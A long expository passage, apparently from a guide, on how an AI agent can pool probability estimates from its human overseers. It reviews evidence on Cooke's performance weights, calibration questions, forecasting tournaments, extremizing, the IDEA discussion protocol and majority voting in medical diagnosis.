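Cooke took the 13 panels with at least 16 questions, split each panel's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. In 2014 Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split, which meant 1,022 splits for ten questions and 131,070 for seventeen. Performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies, although some of those were parts of one large study with the same experts.

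Colson and Cooke ran Eggstaff's code, with some errors corrected, on 33 newer panels. Weights set with only a few questions are mostly noise, but using more questions to set them leaves fewer for the test, which makes it harder to tell the pools apart. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions, because these weights vary less and are closer to those of the full study. Performance weights then beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

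The results for other splits are useful to anyone with a short record. With only 20% of the questions used to set the weights (one to three per panel), performance weights beat equal weights in 19 of 33 panels, no better than chance. With half the questions, they did so in 22.

In 2021, Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. If the results for the earlier 33 panels stood unchanged, performance weights beat equal weights in all 16 of the added panels.

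| Test | Questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | one at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | about a fifth | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2021 | about a fifth | 42 of 49 panels |

If the methods were equally good, the probability of 42 or more wins in 49 would be about 2 in 10 million. That figure assumes the panels are independent, which probably overstates the evidence, because some panels cover the same subject. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists six panels on grants to enrol children in health insurance and four on antibiotic resistance in different countries. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain 42 wins in 49, though it is harder to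 say what performance weights do better.

### What the winning score rewards

On the questions held back, the performance-weighted pools had lower statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated pool would average about 0.5. The performance-weighted pools still did better overall because they were more informative, by a factor of about two in Colson and Cooke's panels, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Cooke and colleagues consider the gain in informativeness worth the loss in accuracy, since 0.43 is still a respectable score.

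A panel with ten questions leaves only two for the test, which is too few to reliably detect ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a pool's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that these are exactly right for a normally distributed quantity. On two questions, its accuracy score will average 0.56. Its informativeness is 0.55, so the product of the two averages 0.31. If the range is halved without any new information, the percentiles become 40, 50 and 60. The 90% range then contains only 59% of true values, and average accuracy falls to 0.32. But informativeness rises to 1.15, so the overconfident pool gets a higher average product, 0.37.

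With twenty test questions, the well-calibrated pool would win easily. The 42 wins show that performance weights give narrower ranges with modestly lower measured accuracy, but they don't show that the narrower ranges are the right width, because there were so few test questions.

In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tried five measures of accuracy on the same 49 panels. Four favoured performance weights over equal weights. The exception was a measure that rewards ranges that are too wide. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the chi-square formula. However, Cooke was one of the researchers, and the team appears to have scored the pools on the same questions that set the weights.

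### Better best guesses, mostly without weights

Another test is how close the pool's median comes to the true value. This is a more independent check because the Classical Model doesn't reward closeness. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single number from a panel. The benchmark is to average the experts' best guesses (here, their medians), as most people would. The other two combine the experts' whole distributions, with equal or performance weights, and take the median of the result.

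The benchmark's typical error was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool, so the pools reduced the error by 32% and 39%. Cooke and colleagues describe the same ratios as improvements of 46% and 65%.

To measure the benefit of the weights alone, we divide 1.65 by 1.46, which gives 1.13. The equally weighted pool's error was therefore only 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining the distributions, which requires no calibration questions. The 2019 working paper put the two gains at 58% and 29%, so the weights contributed more in that earlier analysis.

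The salmonella question described earlier shows why combining distributions helps. The medians of the weighted and unweighted pools were both close to the truth, and only the average of the experts' medians was far off. In a smaller example from the working paper, two experts have medians of 1 and 9, and both are uncertain by the same factor in either direction. The average of their medians is 5, but the median of their pooled distributions is 3. A few very high guesses raise an average a lot but have much less effect on the median of a pooled distribution.

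Cooke and colleagues don't mention holding back any questions in this comparison, so the weights were probably set using the true answers to the same questions they were tested on. Eggstaff's test did hold questions back, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse a limited set of questions many times, but they suggest that the advantage in best guesses is real.

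### Do the experts really differ?

Equal weights make sense if the differences between experts' scores are just luck. One expert may have been tired, or the questions may have happened to suit another. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning the panel's answers to each question to made-up experts, so that each made-up expert had a mix of real people's answers, one per question. They scored the scrambled panel and repeated the process 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

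The real panels differ from the scrambled ones, so luck alone doesn't explain the differences between experts. Scrambling who gave which answer tends to lower a panel's average accuracy, because it mixes a careful expert's answers with those of overconfident colleagues. If only luck separated the experts, the real average should be above the 95th percentile of the scrambled averages in two or three of the 49 panels. It was above that level in 20 panels, and above the scrambled median in 42.

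Some panels may still have experts who are equally good or equally bad. To estimate how many, Cooke and colleagues calculated the share of each panel's scrambled versions that beat the real one, which is a p-value. The 49 shares added up to 10.64, so they concluded that luck might explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

That estimate is probably too low. If luck explained the differences in all 49 panels, the p-values would average one half and add up to 24.5, so the method would count only half the panels. Doubling the estimate corrects for this and gives about 21 panels, or 43%. This is closer to an upper limit, because panels whose experts do differ also add to the sum. An agent with a handful of overseers should take seriously the possibility that none of them is measurably better than the others.

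Cooke and colleagues argue that equal weights can be at least as good as performance weights only if experts differ just by luck, so rejecting luck also rejects equal weights. This doesn't follow, because experts may differ a great deal in skill and equal weights may still do as well if ten questions are too few to show who is better.

Experts also share many errors, and no set of weights can remove those. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. In the ice-sheet study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variance, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile for 18 of the 20 experts.

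The 2% figure understates how much the experts differ in calibration because it is based on each expert's average percentile. An overconfident expert whose misses fall equally on both sides averages the 50th percentile, just as a perfectly calibrated one does.

Nane and Cooke also ran the scramble test on the size of experts' errors. The ability to give a close best guess, like statistical accuracy, belonged to particular people, but the two were only weakly related. An agent that needs single numbers should therefore test how close each overseer's best guesses are, because the overseer with the best ranges may not have the best guesses.

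### Unstable weights and a failed panel

Results for individual panels varied widely around the average. With 80% of the questions setting the weights, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was 7.5 times that of equal weights in a panel on flight crew errors, but 0.44 times in the San Diego panel, which covered surgical procedures. In the San Diego panel, the performance-weighted pool scored lower than equal weights whatever share of the questions set the weights.

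The ordinary results contained no clear warning. On the questions that set the weights, San Diego's performance-weighted pool had beaten equal weights by 0.61 to 0.36. But the panel was unusual in that its best expert had an accuracy of only 0.03 and its equally weighted pool was more informative than its performance-weighted one. Colson and Cooke found that the best expert's accuracy was the strongest predictor of how well performance weights did. In the larger set of 49 panels, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was on average 2.1 times that of equal weights where the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and only 1.2 times where it was lower.

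Performance weighting can give nearly all the weight to one expert even when the whole panel does badly. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, re-examined a panel on political violence in which all 15 experts who answered every question had accuracy scores below 0.001. The usual procedure for choosing the cutoff gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Being the least inaccurate on 21 questions is a weak reason to give that expert so much weight and the other 14 almost none.

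The ice-sheet weights are also unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them with every possible set of 13 of the panel's 16 calibration questions, 560 sets in all. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Depending on which three questions were left out, the same person could be the only expert counted or not be counted at all.

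Part of this comes from choosing the cutoff that gives the best score, which often leaves only one or two experts. The published ice-sheet estimate used a fixed cutoff of 0.01 and kept eight experts, which should make it steadier. But the two experts with the most weight expected very different amounts of melting, so even moderate changes in their weights would change the result. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method and not any particular set of weights, which is a serious limitation for someone who has to use one particular set.

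### Independent evidence

Most of the favourable results come from Cooke and people who have worked with him. Calleo's study is the most useful outside check, because it scores the pools with a proper scoring rule for percentiles rather than the method's own formula. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some well calibrated and some biased or overconfident, used 20 questions to set their weights, and tested the pools on 40 new questions.

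Performance weights without a cutoff produced errors 16% to 19% lower than equal weights did. With the cutoff chosen to give the best score, errors ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher. These optimized pools put almost all their weight on one or two experts and lost the benefit of averaging. The experts were simulated, and Calleo built in the differences between them, so the size of the gain can't be carried over to real panels. The comparison between the two kinds of performance weights is more informative, and it suggests that an analyst should use the scores to shift weight gradually rather than to pick the best expert.

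Evidence from a real panel supports the same conclusion. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), 11 experts answered 11 calibration questions, and the researchers scored them by the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the true values. Every expert scored far below the equally weighted pool. The researchers didn't test performance weights, but any rule that gave one expert all the weight would have done much worse than equal weights on those questions.

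Researchers have also begun to apply Cooke's weights to panels of language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging is competitive when all the models are strong, and that the weights help most when some models are unreliable. A small set of test questions was enough to be useful, and a larger set made the weights steadier. Cooke's weights are easier to apply to models than to a panel of overseers, because models can answer many more test questions than people can.

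The accuracy score assumes that question outcomes are independent, but calibration questions often share a cause. This problem is Calleo's main subject, and it directly affects an agent's logs. If terrorist attacks surge around the world, an expert who didn't foresee the surge will miss the numbers for several regions at once and look much worse calibrated than she is. In simulations with 30 moderately related questions, the standard score fell below 0.05 for 28% of perfectly calibrated experts, compared with 4% when the questions were independent.

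In three real panels, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the questions are related. For the political violence panel's 21 questions, they ranged from 8 to 15 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

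### How many calibration questions an agent needs

How many questions an agent needs to ask its overseers to set weights depends on how large a difference between them it wants to detect. Most Classical Model panels use about ten, and Rongen and colleagues report that this is considered enough to prefer an accurate expert to an overconfident one. But *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who say that ten questions can't establish whether an expert is calibrated and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. These views can both be right, because an agent doesn't need to detect such small differences before it adjusts the weights.

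Suppose the agent flags an overseer if the true value falls outside her 90% range at least twice in 5 questions, three times in 10 or six times in 30. Each rule wrongly flags a well-calibrated overseer about 7% or 8% of the time. The other rows show how often each rule catches an overseer whose ranges are too narrow, assuming the quantities are normally distributed and the questions are independent.

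| Width of her ranges, compared with the right width | True values caught | Flagged after 5 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 80% | 81% | 24% | 29% | 51% |
| 65% | 71% | 44% | 58% | 90% |
| 50% | 59% | 68% | 85% | 99.6% |

Five questions are too few to rely on. With ten, the agent will usually catch an overseer whose ranges are half as wide as they should be, but will miss most milder cases. With 30, it can detect moderate overconfidence fairly reliably, but will still miss about half of the overseers whose ranges are only a fifth too narrow.

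A reasonable rule would be to keep equal weights until each overseer has answered about 20 largely independent questions. This threshold is a judgment and hasn't been proven, but it matches the number in Calleo's simulations and is well above the ten that left so many real panels with unstable weights. If the agent's questions are as closely related as those in Calleo's three panels, 20 independent questions correspond to roughly 30 to 40 logged ones. For the dam, the questions would need to cover inflows from many separate storms, which could take several years. With ten questions, the agent could reasonably give less weight to an overseer who has missed badly, but it shouldn't rank the others.

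Once it has enough questions, the agent should use the scores without searching for the best cutoff. A low fixed cutoff, like the 0.01 in the ice-sheet study, still discourages overseers from giving ranges that are too narrow. The agent also doesn't have to rely on cross-validation, because it keeps learning the true answers to its questions. Each week it can record the predictions of the equally weighted and performance-weighted pools, using only the weights earned by then, and score both when the true values arrive. It should keep acting on the equally weighted pool until the performance-weighted pool has done better on a good number of new questions.

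## Discussion, track records and averaging in a forecasting tournament

An agent that weights its overseers equally can still get better answers by letting them talk before they answer, asking again when their answers are old, or pushing their average further from 50%. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, tested these methods in a large tournament. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a level playing field that reveals which people, teams or algorithms forecast better.

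The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until it closed. The project paid them a fixed sum regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing best.

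### The Brier score

IARPA scored everyone with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares. For a yes/no question this simplifies to

Brier score = 2(p − x)²

where p is the probability of yes, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

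Suppose the engineer gives a 70% chance that the reservoir will overflow. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it doesn't, the score is 0.98. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. The rule is proper, so it rewards honest answers. The project averaged each person's score over the days a question was open, so an outdated answer kept hurting its author's score until they changed it.

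### Teams, fresh answers and past accuracy

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to join an online team of up to 25. They also gave some randomly chosen people about 45 minutes of training in probability. In the second year, they compared people working alone with teams of up to 15. They also called the 60 best forecasters from the first year, the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

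These are the average Brier scores for the second year, according to when people made the forecast:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among untrained people, those in teams scored 17% lower (lower is better) than those working alone in the first week and 38% lower in the last. Among trained people, the gap grew from 5% to 33%. Teams seem to help most once their members have had time to gather and share information. People chose which questions to answer, which could distort these averages, but teams also did clearly better when the researchers standardized the scores within each question. The researchers had taught team members how to explain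 their forecasts and criticize other people's constructively, so a group without this preparation might gain less.

Seeing other people's numbers helped less than talking to them. In the last week of first-year questions, untrained people scored 0.31 alone, 0.30 if they saw the crowd's forecasts and 0.22 in teams (lower is better). People trained in probability scored 0.29, 0.23 and 0.19 in the same conditions.

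The table also shows why the project favoured recent forecasts. In every row, forecasts from the last week scored at least 43% lower than those from the first. Yet the average forecaster made only 1.8 forecasts per question, so a pool that counted everyone's latest answer equally would have included many old ones. Even forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. An agent can do better than discount old answers, because it can ask again. If the river has risen since the hydrologist answered at noon, the agent should ask her for a new number before it decides.

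Past accuracy was also a good guide. Superforecasters scored 38% lower than trained members of ordinary teams in the first week and 56% lower in the last. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review of this research, reports that the correlation between people's performance in one year and the next was 0.65, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. However, besides being more skilled, superforecasters knew they were an elite, worked with other strong forecasters and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The table can't separate the effects of these differences.

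For its official forecasts, the project gave more weight to forecasters who were accurate or updated often, discounted older answers and extremized the result. AI Impacts reports that these forecasts beat the control group, a plain average of ordinary forecasters, by more than 60%. That figure includes the benefit of training and teams, and neither AI Impacts nor Mellers and colleagues report how much each of the three statistical steps contributed. Choosing good forecasters probably accounted for a lot of the improvement, since individual superforecasters did almost as well as the full algorithm and one of them beat it in the second year.

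### Extremizing, and what each answer rests on

Suppose all three overseers at the dam put the chance of an overflow at 70%. The linear pool and the geometric pool both give 70%, whatever the overseers' reasons.

If the overseers all read the same weather forecast and know nothing else, 70% is the right estimate. The second and third answers repeat the first, so the agent learns from them only that nobody misread the forecast.

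Suppose each overseer started from 50% and moved to 70% after seeing different evidence. The hydrologist has watched the river gauges, the engineer has found a jammed spillway and the official has had a call from a town upstream. Each overseer's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. If the three pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, together they multiply the odds by 2.33³ = 12.7, which gives a probability of about 93%. If two of the overseers are instead relying on the same phone call, there are only two separate pieces of evidence, and the probability is about 84%.

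Extremizing is a shortcut for this calculation. The analyst multiplies the log-odds of the pooled probability by a number a:

log-odds of the final answer = a × log-odds of the pool

In the example, a is 1 if all the evidence is shared, 2 if there are two separate pieces and 3 if there are three. According to AI Impacts, the Good Judgment Project chose how far to extremize based on how diverse and sophisticated the forecasters were. McAndrew and colleagues describe similar corrections for whole distributions, which reshape either each expert's distribution or the pooled one.

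A wrong choice of a can make the agent's forecasts considerably worse. If the true chance is 70% and the agent says 93%, its average Brier score rises from 0.42 to 0.52, slightly worse than if it always said 50%. If the true chance is 93% and the agent says 70%, its average score rises from 0.14 to 0.24. The two mistakes do the same harm on average, but their effects on individual forecasts differ. When the reservoir overflows, having said 93% instead of 70% improves the score by 0.17. When it doesn't, the score gets worse by 0.74. Someone who extremizes too much can therefore score well for a long time before a few misses wipe out the gains. AI Impacts interviewed an expert who suspected that something like this had happened in the tournament, and who thought later data suggested that the success of extremizing there was a fluke.

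The formula also assumes that people started from 50%, which the overseers at the dam probably didn't. Suppose, as before, that one in ten storms like this one overflows the dam. All three overseers know this, and each has independent evidence that alone raises the chance to 30%. Multiplying the odds correctly, with the starting odds counted only once, gives 86%. Extremizing with a = 3 pushes the answer away from 50%, so it lowers 30% to 7%. Someone who saw only the three answers couldn't tell that this was a mistake.

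So the agent should ask each overseer for a probability and three other things: how often they think this happens in general, what they have seen that changes that estimate, and where they got that information. It can then count the separate pieces of evidence instead of guessing a value for a. If it still can't tell whether the overseers' evidence is shared, it should choose a forecast between the one for shared evidence and the one for separate evidence. For example, if it thinks 70% and 93% are equally likely to be the right answer, its best forecast is their average, 81%.

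### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

The agent could also let the overseers exchange the evidence themselves. The best-known procedure for this is Delphi, in which experts fill in a questionnaire separately and a facilitator sends everyone the group's answers without names. The experts then answer again, usually for a few rounds, and never communicate directly. Delphi's inventors wanted the group to reach a consensus, but many current users don't insist on one.

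Hanea, McBride and colleagues review the evidence on Delphi in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Delphi can improve accuracy from round to round, but answers can also converge without becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on whether the experts see each other's reasons as well as their numbers. Because the experts can't talk freely, they may never discover that they have understood a question differently.

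The same researchers developed a protocol called IDEA to keep Delphi's private answers while allowing open discussion, and tested it in the IARPA tournament. It has four steps:

1. Investigate. Each person researches the question alone and gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability, in that order. Asking for the bounds first keeps people from fixing on their best guess.
2. Discuss. Everyone sees the group's estimates and talks about the differences, online or in person. A facilitator makes sure that they compare evidence and agree on what the words mean.
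3. Estimate. Each person answers again, privately and anonymously.
4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the second answers with a formula, which can be a plain average.

IDEA differs from an ordinary meeting because people give their second answers privately. They may have to reveal their first estimates when they defend them, but nobody has to know whether the discussion changed their answers. Since the analyst combines the answers, the group has no reason to pretend to agree.

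At the dam, the discussion might show that the hydrologist's 5% was her estimate of the chance that water would go over the top of the wall, while the other two had also counted water flowing through the emergency spillway.

### What discussion and weights each contributed

Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten used IDEA on 155 of the tournament's questions. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) found in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that the protocol did well against both an equally weighted linear pool and a prediction market, where people trade contracts on an event and the price serves as its probability. Some results weren't statistically significant, and the researchers thought the study might have been too small to detect important effects.

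In the later analysis of discussion and weights, most people had better Brier scores after discussion than before. When they changed their minds, their estimates usually moved towards the actual outcome. But Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group of people who answered twice without talking. A second look at the question, or a few more days of news, could have produced some of the improvement.

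People who wrote more comments and shared or read more material had better scores, and the correlations were strong. Mellers and colleagues found the same tendency in their teams, but the correlations were only about 0.2. Both results may arise because people who care about a question talk more and forecast better. The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence that working together improves individual forecasts, because it randomly assigned people to teams.

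The evidence for performance weights is weaker. Hanea and colleagues had enough data to calculate Cooke's weights for only one group in one year. The weights improved the group's score slightly, but chance could easily explain the improvement, and they describe the test as in-sample, which favours the weights. But a benefit would also be hard to find in this group, because its members had all been among the previous year's best performers and so probably differed less in skill than members of an ordinary group.

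That group is also a useful check on the superforecasters, because the researchers didn't tell its members that they were special. It still did better than the other groups, though the difference was again not statistically significant. This suggests that past accuracy matters even when people don't have elite status to motivate them.

Discussion also made people more confident, in that their ranges became narrower. How much the ranges narrowed had little to do with how active people were in the discussion, and Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges caused the change. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Among the 53 people who had answered at least 20 questions, narrower ranges had no significant relationship with better Brier scores at the 5% level. An agent therefore shouldn't give an overseer more weight for sounding surer after a discussion.

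### What a group loses by talking

The usual argument against discussion is that it leads people to make similar errors. Mellers and colleagues list several ways this happens. In an information cascade, people follow the first speakers and keep their own doubts to themselves. Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows and neglect what only one member knows, which is the evidence the agent most needs.

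The size of the loss depends on the size of the group. If each person's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Suppose people's errors are independent at first and a discussion halves each person's error variance. The average still becomes less accurate if the discussion raises the correlation between errors above 0.11 for ten people, or above 0.5 for three. In practice, errors are rarely independent before the discussion. If the correlation was already 0.2, because everyone reads the same weather forecast, the limits rise to 0.51 for ten people and 0.9 for three. An agent with three overseers has much less to lose from correlated errors than a pollster with a thousand respondents, so it can usually let the overseers talk to each other.

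This arithmetic also shows a gap in the evidence from the Good Judgment Project's teams, because those Brier scores measure individuals' accuracy. A person can improve her own score by moving towards the crowd's average, but if everyone does this, the average doesn't become more accurate. To show that discussion improves the pooled forecast, researchers need to score that forecast and measure how similar individuals' errors have become.

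The IDEA researchers measured how strongly people's answers were correlated within groups, given the outcomes, and describe the pattern before and after discussion as effectively the same. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* makes the weaker claim that the loss of independence was relatively modest and that better group accuracy compensated for it. I find this fairly convincing for IDEA, where people give both their first and second answers privately, but we can infer little from it about a meeting where the most senior person speaks first and everyone then votes by raising a hand.

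Members of a well-run team can agree and still be wrong. One question in the tournament asked whether there would be a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates as months passed without a clash. Then, on December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned those scores. The event was so hard to foresee that this result is only weak evidence against teams.

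Discussion also changes how the agent should combine the answers. Once the overseers have told each other what they know, each answer should already include everyone's evidence, and extremizing would count it twice. In the example where all three say 70%, discussion can reveal which case applies. Their second answers should move up towards 93% if they had separate evidence and understood each other, but they have no reason to change if they had all read the same forecast. AI Impacts reports that the project's algorithm helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters very little. This may be partly because the superforecasters had already shared their evidence in teams.

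### How many people to include

More recent tournaments have tested how large a pool should be. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Expanding the team to all 274 bots added mostly weaker forecasters and widened the professionals' lead to 12.08 points.

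*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring tournament the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Scores clearly declined as teams grew beyond ten, but the differences among the smaller teams could be noise. Metaculus combined the yes/no forecasts by taking the median, which protects a pool against a few extreme answers but not against a majority of mediocre ones. It ranked the bots on a separate set of about 200 questions, far more than most overseers will ever answer.

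An agent that can reach hundreds of people therefore shouldn't ask all of them. If it has long track records for them, it can choose around five to ten who have done well and count their answers equally. This uses past accuracy without relying on exact weights, which were unstable in the expert panels. An agent with only three overseers and short track records can't choose this way and should keep all three.

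It could, however, add a different kind of forecaster. On questions of fact, the near tie at Metaculus suggests that a few good AI forecasts are worth having alongside the overseers' answers, particularly if they draw on different evidence. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar mixture during the Covid pandemic, combining the forecasts of two human crowds with those of computer models from January to June 2021. The mixture predicted US cases better than the models alone did, and deaths about equally well. The test was small, with only six forecasts of each, but the result is consistent with the idea that a new source helps when it adds information the others lack.

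### A second round at the dam

An agent could run a short version of IDEA in an hour. It would privately ask each overseer for the chance of an overflow and the evidence behind that estimate. It would then send the evidence to all three without names, answer any questions about what "overflow" means, and ask again. It would average the second answers without extremizing them. Three people who know each other will often recognize who supplied which evidence, so the agent must keep at least the second answers private.

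The agent should also keep the first answers. If the hydrologist moves from 5% to 40% after she learns about the jammed spillway, the discussion has worked. But if she can't name anything that changed her mind, she may just have gone along with the other overseers, and the agent should ask her about it before relying on the new average.

The overseers have more at stake than the tournament's volunteers, who risked only their place on a leaderboard. Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether discussion works as well where people seek status or guard information. For example, an engineer may not want to tell the district official that the spillway jammed because somebody skipped an inspection.

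IARPA could check the answer to every question in the tournament, so the researchers could tell that people who changed their minds mostly moved toward the correct answer. Nobody can check in the same way whether it is right to flood the farms, so the agent couldn't tell whether a hydrologist who gave in had been persuaded or had just tired of arguing.

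## Pooling doctors' diagnoses, with and without known answers

Overseers often answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, and so do doctors looking for disease on a scan. Doctors' answers are useful for testing pooling rules because follow-up usually shows who was right. Researchers can combine diagnoses that doctors made separately and count how often the group would have been correct.

### Gains from pooling diagnoses

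In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues pooled more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* summarizes the results. One rule chose the diagnosis that most doctors in a group gave, and another chose the most confident doctor's diagnosis. Either rule could beat the best doctor in the group, but only if the doctors were about equally accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, groups of any size did worse than their best doctor.

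In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in images of the lower back. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists each read 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious problem such as a fracture or a tumour. In a second data set, 14 readers judged MR images in sets of 100, with four or five readers per set. The researchers drew random groups of three to nine readers for the X-rays and three to five for the MR images, and let the majority decide.

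They measured sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that a reader calls abnormal, and specificity, the share of normal images that a reader calls normal. Youden's index adds the two and subtracts 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. At every group size, all 250 simulated X-ray groups scored higher than the average of their members. Going from one reader to three produced the largest gain.

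Beating the best member was harder. For each group of three, the researchers used 70% of the images to identify the best member and measure how much the members' indexes differed, then compared the majority with that member on the other 30%. The majority tended to do better if the indexes differed by less than 0.17 on average, and worse if they differed by more.

Most diagnosis involves choosing among more than two possible answers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Each person's first diagnosis got 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The researchers added up each diagnosis's points across the group and counted the group as correct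 if the right answer was among its top three. Accuracy rose from 62.5% for one person to 75% for two, 80% for five and 86% for nine.

Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, object that this scoring favoured the right answer. The scorer counted different names for the correct disease as one answer, but nobody did this for the wrong diagnoses, so votes for those remained split. Their program matched the diagnoses to a standard medical vocabulary, and they discarded the 13% it couldn't match. On the 1,333 cases where it could identify the correct answer, accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten. The gain was at least as large as before, so the uneven scoring can't explain it.

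Neither study compared groups with their best member. Barnett and colleagues did compare groups of non-specialists with specialists working in their own field. Pairs of non-specialists were right 78% of the time, and the specialists 66%. But on those cases the specialists were only about two percentage points better than individual non-specialists, so the pairs' advantage is what we would expect from the cancer and back studies.

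### Why the members need to be about equally accurate

Suppose three readers are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors. The majority is right if all three are right (0.75³ = 42%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42%), which makes 84% in total.

If instead one reader is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best reader. The two weaker readers outvote the best reader's wrong answer in 3.6% of cases and their right answer in 14.4%, which makes voting 10.8 percentage points less accurate than following the best reader.

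The group can avoid this loss if it knows how accurate its members are. Give each reader the weight

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the reader's accuracy. Add the weights of those who say yes, subtract the weights of those who say no, and answer yes if the total is positive. This follows from multiplying the odds, as in the first section. If yes and no are equally likely at the start and errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p), and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying.

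The 90% reader gets a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each. The weaker two total 0.81, so they can never outvote the best reader, and the group is right 90% of the time. The agent can still use their answers to judge how sure to be. The best reader's answer has a 95% chance of being right if both others agree with it, and an 80% chance if both disagree.

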